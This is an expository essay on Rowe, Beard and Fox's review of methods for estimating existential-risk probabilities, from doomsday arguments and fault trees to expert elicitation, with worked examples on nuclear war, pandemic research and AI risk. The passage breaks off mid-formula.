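# Thomas Rowe on Methods for Estimating the Likelihood of Existential Hazards

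## What did Thomas Rowe and his co-authors evaluate, and by what standards?

Thomas Rowe is a moral and political philosopher who works mostly on fairness and risk. He completed his doctorate at the London School of Economics (LSE) in 2017, spent three years as a postdoctoral fellow at Virginia Tech, lectured at King's College London until 2024 and returned to the LSE as a Fellow in 2025. His CV lists papers on equality under severe uncertainty (2018, with Alex Voorhoeve), on whether a risk of harm can itself be a harm (2021) and on lotteries and queues (2024, with Gil Hersch). He also wrote a review, with SJ Beard and James Fox, of the methods researchers use to estimate the probability of human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

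Rowe presented an early version of this work in a talk in July 2017 at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. A year later, Rowe and Beard (2018) compared eight methods in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* and appended an annotated list of published estimates. Fox then joined as a third author, and the journal Futures published the much-revised paper online in December 2019 as *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*. The paper is dated 2020, and Beard, Rowe and Fox (2024) reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk*. The co-authors use "existential" broadly to cover extinction, the collapse of civilisation and any major catastrophe that people commonly associate with them, because the studies they review define the word differently.

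### Why the numbers are hard to come by

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn down every year, but there is no record of human extinctions from which to estimate their likelihood. In both papers, the co-authors quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that theories about the end of the world "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". A later review, *Extinction of the human species*, distinguishes three difficulties: some hazards are so rare that few records exist, some have no precedent, and some arise from interactions between several risks.

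An estimate may also lead people to take a threat seriously and act to reduce it, which makes the estimate too high. Beard and colleagues therefore assume "business as usual", meaning that people keep putting about as much effort into reducing a risk as they did when it was assessed. They suspect that this assumption overstates future risk because it leaves out new technology and better governance, but they add that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile.

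Then there is the matter of what the number means. On the frequentist notion, a probability is how often an event occurs over many repetitions, so an assessor needs a record of comparable events. On the subjective notion, also called Bayesian, a probability is a degree of belief. The assessor starts from a prior, the probability assigned before looking at the evidence in hand, and revises it by Bayes' theorem:

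P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence and P(H) is the prior. Rowe and Beard report that almost everyone who studies existential risk accepts the subjective notion of probability, because frequencies are of little use without a suitable record. They say some public health policymakers still look down on it. Both papers consider the two notions together and grade methods on how well they produce a probability of either kind.

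A drawback of the subjective notion of probability is that someone has to choose a prior. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous, another thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, and both then learn something that is twice as likely if the technology is dangerous than if it is not. Their estimates rise to about 2 and 18 per cent. After ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength, they would be at about 91 and 99 per cent, and their starting points would hardly matter. For most existential hazards, assessors never get that much evidence, so their estimates still depend heavily on the prior.

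### What an estimate is for

Rowe and Beard discuss three purposes for estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe (prediction, prioritisation and coordination) before they turn to methods. Prediction requires an accurate probability, for instance to weigh the cost of a safeguard against its expected benefit or to set an insurance premium. Prioritisation may only require knowing that one catastrophe is more likely than another. Coordination is the least demanding. People who agree on little else may still agree that a risk is above some lower bound, and a placeholder estimate they all accept lets them get on with other work or gives them something to show an audience that insists on numbers.

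The same paper distinguishes estimates used "in context", which directly help to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, from those used "out of context" to set a discount rate, raise awareness or justify more research. Problems arise when people take an estimate made for one purpose and use it for another.

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change is the clearest case. Rowe and Beard attribute to it a 10 per cent chance of human extinction by the end of the century, but that figure came from Stern's choice of a pure discount rate, not from how dangerous climate change is. A pure discount rate is the yearly percentage by which future welfare counts for less than present welfare, and one respectable reason for discounting is that there may be nobody around to enjoy the future. Spread evenly over a hundred years, a 10 per cent chance of extinction is roughly 0.1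 per cent a year. Rowe and Beard say Stern chose the highest rate he thought defensible, knowing that most of his readers wanted an even higher one.

They quote nothing from Stern as evidence of this motive, and they acknowledge that the astronomer Martin Rees's gloomy forecasts also influenced him, so their reading is plausible but unproven. The warning holds either way, because the figure was introduced as a parameter in an argument about discounting, and a reader who copies it into a table of extinction risks has no reason to expect it to be accurate. Bias can also lower estimates. Martin Hellman left the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 out of his estimate of the chance of nuclear war so as not to seem alarmist.

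### The review and its four criteria

For the 2018 working paper, the co-authors searched three catalogues: Bruce Schneier's list of resources on existential risk, an early version of an online "Doomsday Database", and the bibliography of *Global Challenges*, a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong. They also followed up citations and asked colleagues. The resulting list has 32 entries under eleven headings. Ten come from Pamlin and Armstrong's report, which is the only source listed for ecological catastrophe, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and "unknown consequences".

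The list roughly doubled for the 2020 paper. The paper's highlights mention 67 claims about 13 kinds of hazard, while its text mentions 66 sources. The difference may be a numbering error, since the notes give two different works the number 4. Each "source" is an entry rather than a separate publication. One survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom accounts for five entries, so there is less independent work than either total suggests.

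Beard and colleagues then grade ten methods on four criteria, each with three considerations behind it.

| Criterion | What the co-authors consider |
|---|---|
| Rigour | Whether the method draws on a broad range of information and expertise; whether it has a suitable way of turning this into a judgement; how easily assessors can add new information or combine several judgements |
| Uncertainty | Whether assessors can put a figure on their confidence; whether the method tends to ignore or compound sources of uncertainty; whether it helps people to spot and overcome bias |
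| Accessibility | How long a reasonable job takes; how much expertise the lead researcher needs; what other barriers exist |
| Utility | Whether scientists and non-scientists find the result credible; whether it provides useful numbers; whether it yields further insight into the risk and how to manage it |

The marks are Very Low, Low, Medium and High, with a few split marks such as High/Medium. The co-authors rightly call the framework informal, since no rule determines the mark from the considerations. They also decline to say how much each criterion should count because, they say, this depends on what the assessment is for. That is sensible, but they also name three "top scorers" for the analysis as a whole, which requires weighting the criteria somehow, if only equally.

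The unaided opinion of a single expert got High for handling uncertainty in the 2018 paper and Very Low in the 2020 paper, partly because the criterion had changed. The earlier criterion gave credit for producing a usable answer when little is known, while the later one is whether a method exposes uncertainty and corrects for bias. The later criterion is better, since an expert can always offer a confident guess. But a mark that can move from one end of the scale to the other in two years is the considered opinion of a few well-read people, which is itself one of the kinds of evidence under review.

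### What they took from Tonn and Stiefel, and what they refused

The closest earlier work is Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel's *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks* (2013), which judged a set of methods against nine criteria. Two were how much effort the method requires from assessors and how much effort it takes to implement and update. The others were whether the method can model human extinction itself, can use scientific estimates of contributing events, is transparent, is acceptable to academics, is credible and useful to policymakers, is easy to explain to non-experts, and is accurate in other contexts. Tonn and Stiefel did not rank the methods overall.

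Beard and colleagues endorse most of their recommendations and adopt their descriptions of how one person might reason systematically towards an estimate. Most of the nine criteria have some counterpart among the four, but accuracy in other contexts has none, at least by name. This is a real loss, because a method's record on questions whose answers later became known is about the only hard evidence of its worth. The co-authors discuss such records when they cover forecasters and prediction markets, but they don't score methods on them separately.

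Rowe and his co-authors disagree with Tonn and Stiefel about what to do with the results. Tonn and Stiefel wanted a panel of experts to consider the output of every method before giving their own overall judgements. In 2018 Rowe and Beard objected that this risks using results outside the setting where they make sense, which is the Stern problem again. The 2020 paper adds that the panel would merge very different perspectives into one, lose insight, introduce bias, and make the process so laborious that researchers might not start. It advises researchers to "let a thousand flowers bloom" and pick the method that suits the task.

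The objection about labour is fair, but the one about flattening is weaker, partly because nobody had tried the experiment and partly because of what the co-authors recommend elsewhere. They want an integrated assessment of existential risk, which somebody must eventually assemble from unlike parts. They also favour the Delphi technique, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise after seeing anonymous summaries of each other's answers and reasons. A Delphi panel that read model results beforehand would be much like what Tonn and Stiefel seem to have had in mind.

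### No winner, and too many bad numbers

Every method in the 2020 paper scores Low or Very Low on at least one criterion. The three that do best overall all do badly on accessibility: Bayesian networks (diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones leading to it), the adaptation of large scientific models, and the more elaborate forms of expert elicitation.

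Beard and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers use the methods. They argue that any of the ten can be done well or badly, and that people who study existential risk keep repeating badly made estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most other estimates, and volcanologists often regard it as pessimistic. The paper gives examples like this one but no count of how often researchers pass over a better figure, so its claim that this happens in "many cases" rests on the impression its authors formed from reading the literature closely. They attribute the problem to concern for reputation, since admitting uncertainty makes an author look less credible and laying out the reasoning gives others the chance to find mistakes.

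One remedy is to report confidence separately from probability, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. In IPCC usage "likely" means a probability of 66 to 100 per cent, "very likely" 90 to 100, "very unlikely" 0 to 10 and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1. A separate confidence rating reflects the amount of evidence and how far the experts agree about it. In 2013, for example, the IPCC concluded with medium confidence that 1983–2012 was likely the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere. The confidence rating is useful because estimates with the same probability can differ in how well they are supported. Two assessors may both put the probability of a catastrophe at 1 per cent, one after a survey of asteroid orbits and the other on a hunch about future machines, but only the second estimate is likely to change much when new evidence arrives.

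A wide interval conveys some of the same doubt, but Rowe and Beard fear that policymakers misread it. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler estimated with 90 per cent confidence that the yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001 and 7 per cent. An official might conclude from this range that nobody knows anything about the risk, and ignore it. Rowe and Beard think an upper end of 7 per cent a year is itself a reason to pay attention.

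They also hope that confidence ratings would encourage experts to seek agreement, but this benefit is doubtful. Both papers warn that experts in a small field share biases and influence one another, and a rating that rises with agreement would reward the agreement this produces.

The 2018 working paper proposed a second remedy, a "hierarchy of evidence" for probabilities, modelled on the rankings that medical researchers use for clinical studies. It ranks estimates from least to most arbitrary, starting with frequencies from the historical record, followed by judgements with substantial evidence and a clear method behind them, pooled expert opinion, a single expert's opinion, and intuitive guesses. Rowe and Beard offered it as a sketch, and the 2020 paper omits it without explanation. The 2020 paper's findings would have made the hierarchy hard to defend. It rates extrapolation from historical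 data Low for rigour and points out that analysts can get very different answers from the same record, so the hierarchy would have put one of the weaker methods at the top.

### Baum's reply

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and whose work on nuclear war the co-authors had praised as good practice, answered in Futures in 2020 with *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*. The exchange was friendly; Baum called the review excellent and meant to build on it. The reply's main technical point is that the probability of an existential catastrophe from some event is a product:

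P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the event, such as a nuclear war, happens. P₂ is the probability that its severity, S, reaches the threshold for an existential catastrophe, S_T, which here is the collapse of civilisation. An assessor calculates P₂ by drawing up a probability distribution for severity and taking the share at or above S_T. Estimating the two factors requires different research, since P₂ depends largely on how well the survivors cope. Catastrophes that unfold at different speeds, or that happen at the same time, complicate the calculation further.

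Pamlin and Armstrong's figures show how much an estimate depends on the threshold. For nuclear war in the next hundred years, they give 5 per cent for an impact that could set off a chain leading to permanent collapse, and 0.005 per cent for permanent collapse or extinction itself. The first figure is a thousand times the second, and for a global pandemic the ratio is fifty thousand. The 2018 list puts both kinds of estimate under a single heading, with a 4 per cent yearly chance of an influenza pandemic, which is a P₁, alongside Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.0001 per cent for a pandemic that permanently ends civilisation. The co-authors knew of this difficulty, and state in the 2020 paper that it deals only with probability and that some of its sources concern lesser events whose severity is still to be determined. Baum's formula turns this caveat into a requirement by which an assessor can be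 judged.

In their answer, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) welcomed the reply and raised a worry that terms like "existential catastrophe" can be normative as well as descriptive. This affects the threshold, S_T. If it is the collapse of civilisation, where it lies is a question of fact, though a murky one. But if it is the loss of most of what would make the future worth having, people with different values will set it differently and get different probabilities from the same forecast. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, criticises the simplest factual definition, human extinction, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that abstract definitions in this field often hide moral assumptions. The formula still works for any stated threshold, but two people can both use it correctly and be estimating different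 things.

Baum's second point is that the best methods are also the most difficult to implement. The co-authors' own table shows this pattern for nine of the ten methods, with rigour going up as accessibility goes down. The exception is weighting experts by past performance or reputation, which scores poorly on both. These marks are informal, so the pattern is suggestive at best. The co-authors accept the trade-off but deny that researchers have reached the point where it limits them. Most people can learn in a few hours, with free tools, to give reliable estimates of their own uncertainty, and writing down one's assumptions takes an afternoon. Hardly any of the individual estimates in the review show signs of either. That observation is more useful to a small research group, which can act on it without waiting for the money to build a Bayesian network.

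The last disagreement is about whether anyone needs to know the probability. Baum holds that decisions only sometimes depend on it, and that analysts should work on the ones that do. The co-authors replied by stressing the context in which people make such claims, a point that goes back to their 2018 working paper. In that paper they wrote that exact figures are strictly necessary only for prediction, and may not even be appropriate for prioritising. By 2020 they were saying that prioritising risks, and trading one off against another, require quantification. The later view is closer to the truth for hard choices. A safeguard that lowers a risk and has no drawbacks is worth having whatever the probability. But a funder deciding whether to support work on a dangerous virus faces a risk either way, because the work might produce a vaccine and the virus might escape from the laboratory. The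 funder needs some idea of how much likelier one risk is than the other and how bad each would be, not just which is likelier.

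## How well do formal arguments, historical data and models work?

A funder weighing a possible vaccine against a possible laboratory escape needs probabilities for both. Five of the ten methods that Beard and colleagues graded produce probabilities without a survey of experts, although most of the five still involve some opinion. An asterisk marks a grade that Beard and colleagues were less sure of.

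| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal arguments | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |

### Formal arguments

The doomsday argument uses nothing but our position in human history. Brandon Carter, Richard Gott and John Leslie all developed versions of it. In Gott's, the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the lifetime of our species, so there is a 2.5 per cent chance that it falls in the last 2.5 per cent. If it does, the time remaining is at most 1/39 of the time already past. Take humanity to be 200,000 years old, and there is a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction within about 5,100 years. More generally,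 if T is the time past:

P(extinction within F years) = F / (T + F)

For the next hundred years this comes to about 0.05 per cent.

Another version counts births instead of years. On rough figures of 117 billion births so far and 13 billion over the coming century, the same formula gives a 10 per cent chance of extinction this century. Switching from years to births makes the estimate two hundred times higher, without any new evidence about weapons, viruses or the climate. Published figures disagree in the same way, and Beard and colleagues cite one of 20 per cent for the century. We also have information that the argument leaves out, so it is not enough for a defender to say that, with no other information, we have no reason to think our position special. The argument also doesn't specify whether to count years or births, or which ancestors to include.

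Two related arguments have produced even less. The simulation argument links our chance of imminent extinction to the chance that we live in a computer simulation, and the Great Filter argument links it to the chance of intelligent life elsewhere. Several authors cite an unpublished 2006 working paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate based on the Great Filter, but Beard and colleagues could find no copy online.

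They still think formal arguments are useful for supplying a prior. But an assessor who takes that prior from the doomsday argument, and has little evidence to correct it, may carry that factor of two hundred into the final estimate.

### Counting past events

Extrapolation estimates a hazard's likelihood from how often it has happened. The 4 per cent yearly chance of an influenza pandemic in the 2018 list, for example, comes from a count of about ten in 250 years. This assumes that the process behind the count is steady, which it may not be. Rowe and Beard cite Parkfield in California, where six earthquakes between 1857 and 1966 came roughly 22 years apart. Seismologists predicted the next one for 1988, but it came in 2004.

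An assessor can estimate the likelihood of events larger than any on record by fitting a curve to smaller ones and extending it. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did this for terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, using a power law in which the share of attacks that kill more than x people falls as x to the power −0.5. At five billion deaths, the share is about 1.4 in 100,000. They assumed one attack a year and guessed that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million a year. Rowe and Beard describe the 0.5 as the ratio between one order of magnitude and the next, but the published answer is correct only if 0.5 is the exponent. On their reading, the risk would be about 85 times higher. Both figures depend on a curve fitted to attacks with few deaths still holding at five billion.

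A third approach breaks an unprecedented event into steps that have precedents and multiplies their probabilities. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, did this for nuclear war. He considered one route only, a crisis over Cuba, and explained his inputs in a course handout, Hellman (2012), *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*:

0.06 × 1/3 × (0.1 to 0.5) × (0.1 to 0.5) = 0.0002 to 0.005

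That is 0.02 to 0.5 per cent a year. The first two inputs are counts. Hellman found three events in fifty years that could have started such a crisis (American missiles in Turkey, Reagan's threat to blockade Cuba again, and American missile defences in Eastern Europe), and one of them did. Choosing which events to count still required judgement. The counts are also so small that the usual 95 per cent interval for a rate based on one crisis in fifty years runs from about 0.05 to 11 per cent a year.

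The last two inputs, the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon and the chance that this leads to full-scale war, are opinions. President Kennedy put the odds of war in 1962 between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy thought they were about 1 per cent. Hellman raised the bottom of the range to 10 per cent because Kennedy's advisers hadn't known about the nuclear torpedoes on Soviet submarines and had given little thought to Soviet battlefield weapons in Cuba. This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but it doesn't show that the bottom should be 10 per cent. With Bundy's 1 per cent, the bottom of the final range drops to 0.002 per cent a year. Hellman also used 10 to 50 per cent for the chance of escalation to full-scale war, partly to avoid seeming alarmist.

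Hellman calls the result a lower bound because it leaves out every route to war that doesn't begin in Cuba, but this is true only if the four inputs are about right. The range may also be too wide. Beard and colleagues warn that multiplying the low ends together and the high ends together overstates uncertainty, because several extreme values rarely coincide. That holds when the errors are independent, but here both opinions rest on the same few people's memories of the same two weeks, so if one is too high, the other probably is too.

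Barrett, Baum and Hostetler later used two of Hellman's figures in their model of inadvertent nuclear war, taking 2 per cent as the most likely yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis and 6 per cent as the maximum.

### One model, two answers

Some virologists alter bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn which natural strains could start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, backed a pause in US funding for this work and estimated the danger with a simple product:

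P(pandemic) = P(laboratory infection) × P(global spread)

US records showed four infections in high-containment laboratories over about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the chance of spread at 5 to 60 per cent, so the risk of a pandemic is about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory-year. A US government institute recorded three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1 per cent per full-time worker-year, which gives a pandemic risk of 0.05 to 0.6 per cent per worker-year.

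Ron Fouchier, who ran such experiments at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, replied in January 2015 with *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He multiplied the same two probabilities and got a probability between 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ and 3 × 10⁻¹² per worker-year. Ten people had access to his facility, so he estimated that an infection would start there and spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

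Beard and colleagues describe these estimates as over seven orders of magnitude apart. That is correct per laboratory, where they differ by a factor of about 40 million. Per worker, using the second record, they differ by a factor of about two billion, or nine orders of magnitude. The gap per laboratory breaks down as follows.

| Fouchier's adjustment | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
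| Count viral infections only: fewer than one, instead of four | 4 | US records |
| Count people: 10 in his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | US records |
| Better equipment, training and procedures | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 | 65% efficacy in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | 80% efficacy |
| Less virus shed by protected workers | 100 | Assumption, citing earlier studies |
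| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one or none |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Without them the gap would be about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the figure of 10 arbitrary and objected to using a value of 100 for an unknown. They thought drugs and vaccination would reduce shedding by a factor of five to eight at best. They also accused Fouchier of double-counting, since many workers in the original records had already received vaccines and prompt treatment. A record with no viral infections in N years is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/N, which here is 0.15 per cent per laboratory-year, only slightly below the 0.2 per cent they began with.

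Lipsitch and Inglesby's argument is stronger than Fouchier's, though their own figures are crude. They had listed reasons why these might be too high, such as stricter containment in the laboratories that do this work, and Fouchier was right that an average laboratory is a poor guide to his. But his total is too small to believe. Suppose there is one chance in a million that he has overlooked some way for the virus to get out, and that in this case the risk is the lowest in Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. That possibility alone adds 10⁻¹⁰ a year, more than three times his highest figure for the whole laboratory. He did overlook one way, which is that staff may take dangerous material out of containment because they believe it is harmless, as happened in three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

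### What the record leaves out

Some catastrophes are missing from history because they would have left nobody to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom named this the anthropic shadow. If a disaster struck 500 of 1,000 Earths and killed everyone on 450 of them, historians would survive on the 500 untouched planets and 50 of the others. The disaster would appear in the records of about 9 per cent of the surviving planets, although its true frequency was 50 per cent.

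Beard and colleagues say that most estimates ignore the effect. Max Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for it in their work on particle physics experiments, and David Manheim found that it makes natural pandemic risk very uncertain. The effect hides only events that would have prevented us from existing, and it matters less for hazards that leave records elsewhere. For example, no one would be here to study an asteroid impact that had ended life on Earth, but we can study the craters on the Moon.

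The other gap arises by chance when samples are small. An event with a yearly chance of 0.004 has a 0.996¹⁰⁰, or 67 per cent, chance of not appearing in a hundred years of data, and someone who only counts occurrences will then put its frequency at zero. Gordon Woo, who works on disaster risk, recommends counting near misses as well, which works well for asteroids. A circle ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area, so, ignoring gravity, about a hundred asteroids pass through it for each one that hits. If the yearly chance of a hit is 0.004, a century of observation should show around forty such passes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 16 per cent.

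Other near misses lack this geometry. Rowe and Beard ask whether an aeroplane that misses a building by two metres counts as a near miss, or only one that misses by one metre. They see a dilemma, because leaving near misses out makes the estimate too low, while including them makes it depend on someone's judgement of what nearly happened.

Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, makes the best case for including near misses. Before July 2000 no Concorde had ever crashed, but its tyres failed ten to a hundred times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. These were the first two steps of the accident that killed everyone on board, and engineers could have counted them beforehand. Hellman compares each year since 1955 to a coin toss in which tails means no nuclear war. The coin has come up tails every time, but in 1962 it teetered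 on its edge.

Hellman's comparison with tyre failures is less convincing once he estimates probabilities. In 1999, at Pristina airport in Kosovo, a British general refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to fighting with Russian troops. Hellman gives a rough initial estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that the British general might have agreed with the order, because one of the two generals did. This is a sample of two people on one occasion, whereas tyre failures can be observed dozens of times under similar conditions. Hellman's overall risk estimate in that chapter is around 1 per cent a year. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compared the risk before the war in Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is an increase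 from about 1 to about 17 per cent a year.

### From High to Low in two years

Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation High for rigour in their 2018 working paper, but its rating in the 2020 paper was Low. New evidence can't explain much of the change, because the working paper already covered Hellman's selective list, the influenza dispute and the anthropic shadow.

Both the criterion and the method being judged changed. In 2018 "rigour" meant mainly that a probability was not arbitrary, and a frequency does well by that standard. By 2020 the co-authors emphasised breadth of information and ease of updating. They had also grouped extrapolation with toy models, the simple curves and chains described above, which need many more assumptions.

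A low grade is fair for the chains but harsh for asteroid impacts, where researchers can count craters and track orbits. Giving both the same grade hides that difference. Even estimates based on simple frequencies can be very uncertain, though. The geophysicist Jeffrey Love compared two estimates for extreme solar storms and concluded that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

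### Fault trees

A fault tree starts with a failure and works back to its causes. Under an AND gate, every cause must occur, and the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Under an OR gate, any one cause is enough. If those causes are independent, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that each does not occur and subtracts the result from 1. Adding the causes' probabilities gives a good approximation when they are small.

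Barrett and Baum drew such a tree in 2016 for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. As Rowe and Beard describe it, they asked what would have to be true for the catastrophe to happen, then what would have to be true for each of those things, and found six conditions that must all hold. The tree does not include probabilities for these conditions. If each has a 50 per cent chance given the ones before it, the catastrophe has a 1.6 per cent chance. That rises to 26 per cent if each condition has an 80 per cent chance, and to 53 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. Two people who differ modestly at every step can therefore reach very different estimates, but a tree helps them find the step where they differ most.

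This method still relies on people's opinions. Every source on AI in the 2020 review relied at least partly on subjective judgement. Rowe and Beard add that an analyst may miss a cause, and that causes have causes of their own, so someone must decide how far back to trace them. They suggest stopping at the last point where a policy could make a difference.

The more serious trouble is dependence. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both fail together 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that in 5 per cent of cases a shared cause, such as a power cut, disables both. For each safeguard still to fail 10 per cent of the time overall, it must fail on its own in about 5.3 per cent of the remaining cases. The chance that both fail is then:

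0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

That is 5.3 per cent, over five times the first answer, though neither safeguard has become any less reliable.

Fouchier's calculation treats antiviral drugs and quarantine as independent safeguards, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in twenty goes unnoticed, the two together can't reduce the risk more than twentyfold, yet his factors for them multiply to 500. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's nuclear model similarly treats false signs of attack as independent random events. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace, and American destroyers confronted a submarine armed with a nuclear torpedo. These incidents suggest that dangerous mistakes cluster when forces are on alert, though not all of them were false alarms.

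### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network accounts for shared causes by including them as variables. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of the variables that lead to it. In the example above, the power cut becomes a variable with an arrow to each safeguard. The analyst can also reason from effects back to causes. If she sees the first safeguard fail, the probability of a power cut rises from 5 to 50 per cent, and the probability that the second safeguard has failed rises from 10 to 53 per cent. In an ordinary fault tree with independent safeguards, the second probability would stay at 10 per cent.

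Beard and colleagues cite a proof that every fault tree has a corresponding Bayesian network, so analysts lose nothing in principle by using Bayesian networks instead. But Bayesian networks need many more numbers. A yes-or-no variable with six yes-or-no causes needs 64 conditional probabilities. Rainfall and river records can supply some of these for a flood model, but most will be guesses for an unprecedented catastrophe. Beard and colleagues accept that the modeller's priors can then strongly affect the result.

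When Rowe and his co-authors wrote, nobody had applied a Bayesian network directly to existential risk. The closest case they mention is a model of catastrophic flooding in China. The method therefore scored among their top three because of its record elsewhere, and its High rating for uncertainty is best read as a forecast of how it would do on existential risk. A network records which events depend on which and updates their probabilities consistently, but it can't make sixty-four guesses better informed.

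### Borrowed models

The last method takes a large model built for another purpose and adapts it to study extreme outcomes. Nita Madhav adapted a pandemic model to estimate the effects of a modern Spanish flu, and astronomers use models of near-Earth objects to estimate the chance of an impact. Researchers have adapted climate modelling in at least three ways. Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan (2017) amended the IPCC's modelling to capture more of the uncertainty about emissions. They found a 5 per cent chance that warming would pass 5°C within eight decades, and they include existential threats in that range of warming. Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman (2015) used the uncertainty the IPCC had already reported and put the chance of eventually reaching 6°C at 3 per cent or more on a low-to-medium emissions path and around 10 per cent on a medium-to-high one. Ian Dunlop and David Spratt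 (2017) added slow feedbacks, such as thawing permafrost, that they believed the IPCC had left out, and estimated a 50 per cent chance of more than 4°C of warming.

These figures are based on different thresholds, dates and emissions, so they don't contradict one another and shouldn't be averaged. Beard and colleagues rate the method High on everything except accessibility, but only when the people adapting the model understand it. They are wary of quick corrections and of conclusions drawn from a model's stated uncertainty alone. Climate modellers mostly design for likely outcomes, and when a run produces an extreme one, it can be hard to tell a real danger from a fault in the model.

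All three climate results give only the probability of a given amount of warming, a further limit that the High marks rather obscure. Whether civilisation could survive 6°C of warming depends on harvests, migration and war, which the climate model does not include. John Halstead (2018) put the chance of existential-scale warming at about 3.5 per cent, assuming a threshold of 10°C. The same method would have given a higher figure with a threshold of 6°C, and no climate model can determine which threshold is right.

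## How well does expert judgement work, especially for AI risk?

When researchers have no record of past events or suitable model, they ask people for their opinions. Of the 66 sources that Beard and colleagues reviewed, 45 per cent relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. The co-authors grade five ways of using opinion, again marking the grades they were less sure of with an asterisk.

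| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Simple surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Weighted aggregation | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Enhanced solicitation, such as Delphi | High/Medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

### One person's opinion

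In the simplest method, an expert estimates the probability directly, as Martin Rees did when he gave our civilisation no better than even odds of surviving this century. Beard and colleagues take three more careful procedures from Tonn and Stiefel. In the first, an assessor splits the risk into threats that don't overlap and estimates each one. In the second, she sets aside her prior and judges how strongly each piece of evidence supports survival and how strongly it supports extinction. These two figures needn't add up to 100 per cent. For example, she might judge that humanity's ability to adapt gives 30 per cent support to surviving the next thousand years and 10 per cent to dying out, and leave the other 60 per cent unassigned. In the third, she lists every way she can imagine humanity going extinct, then estimates what share of all possible futures they make up.

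All of this amounts to writing down one's reasoning, yet the co-authors found no good example of it in the literature on existential risk. In the database of estimates that Michael Aird (2020) compiled, individual figures for AI range from 0.05 per cent (James Fodor) to 50 per cent (Buck Shlegeris). Part of this thousandfold spread exists because people were answering different questions. Fodor, for example, considered only one route to catastrophe. But some of the estimates are also unstable. Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, guessed that failure at this would reduce the future's expected value by about 10 per cent, and added: "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

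That remark supports the Very Low mark for handling uncertainty, although the mark in 2018 was up to High. Someone who would give a different number tomorrow has a range in mind, and a single figure doesn't show that range.

### Pooling opinions

The usual argument for asking more people goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose the members of a group judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent. But if each member is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time. The argument works only if the experts are independent and better than chance, and nobody can check whether they are better than chance at predicting extinction.

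For numerical estimates, say that each expert's error has a standard deviation (its typical size) of σ, and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of the average of n experts is:

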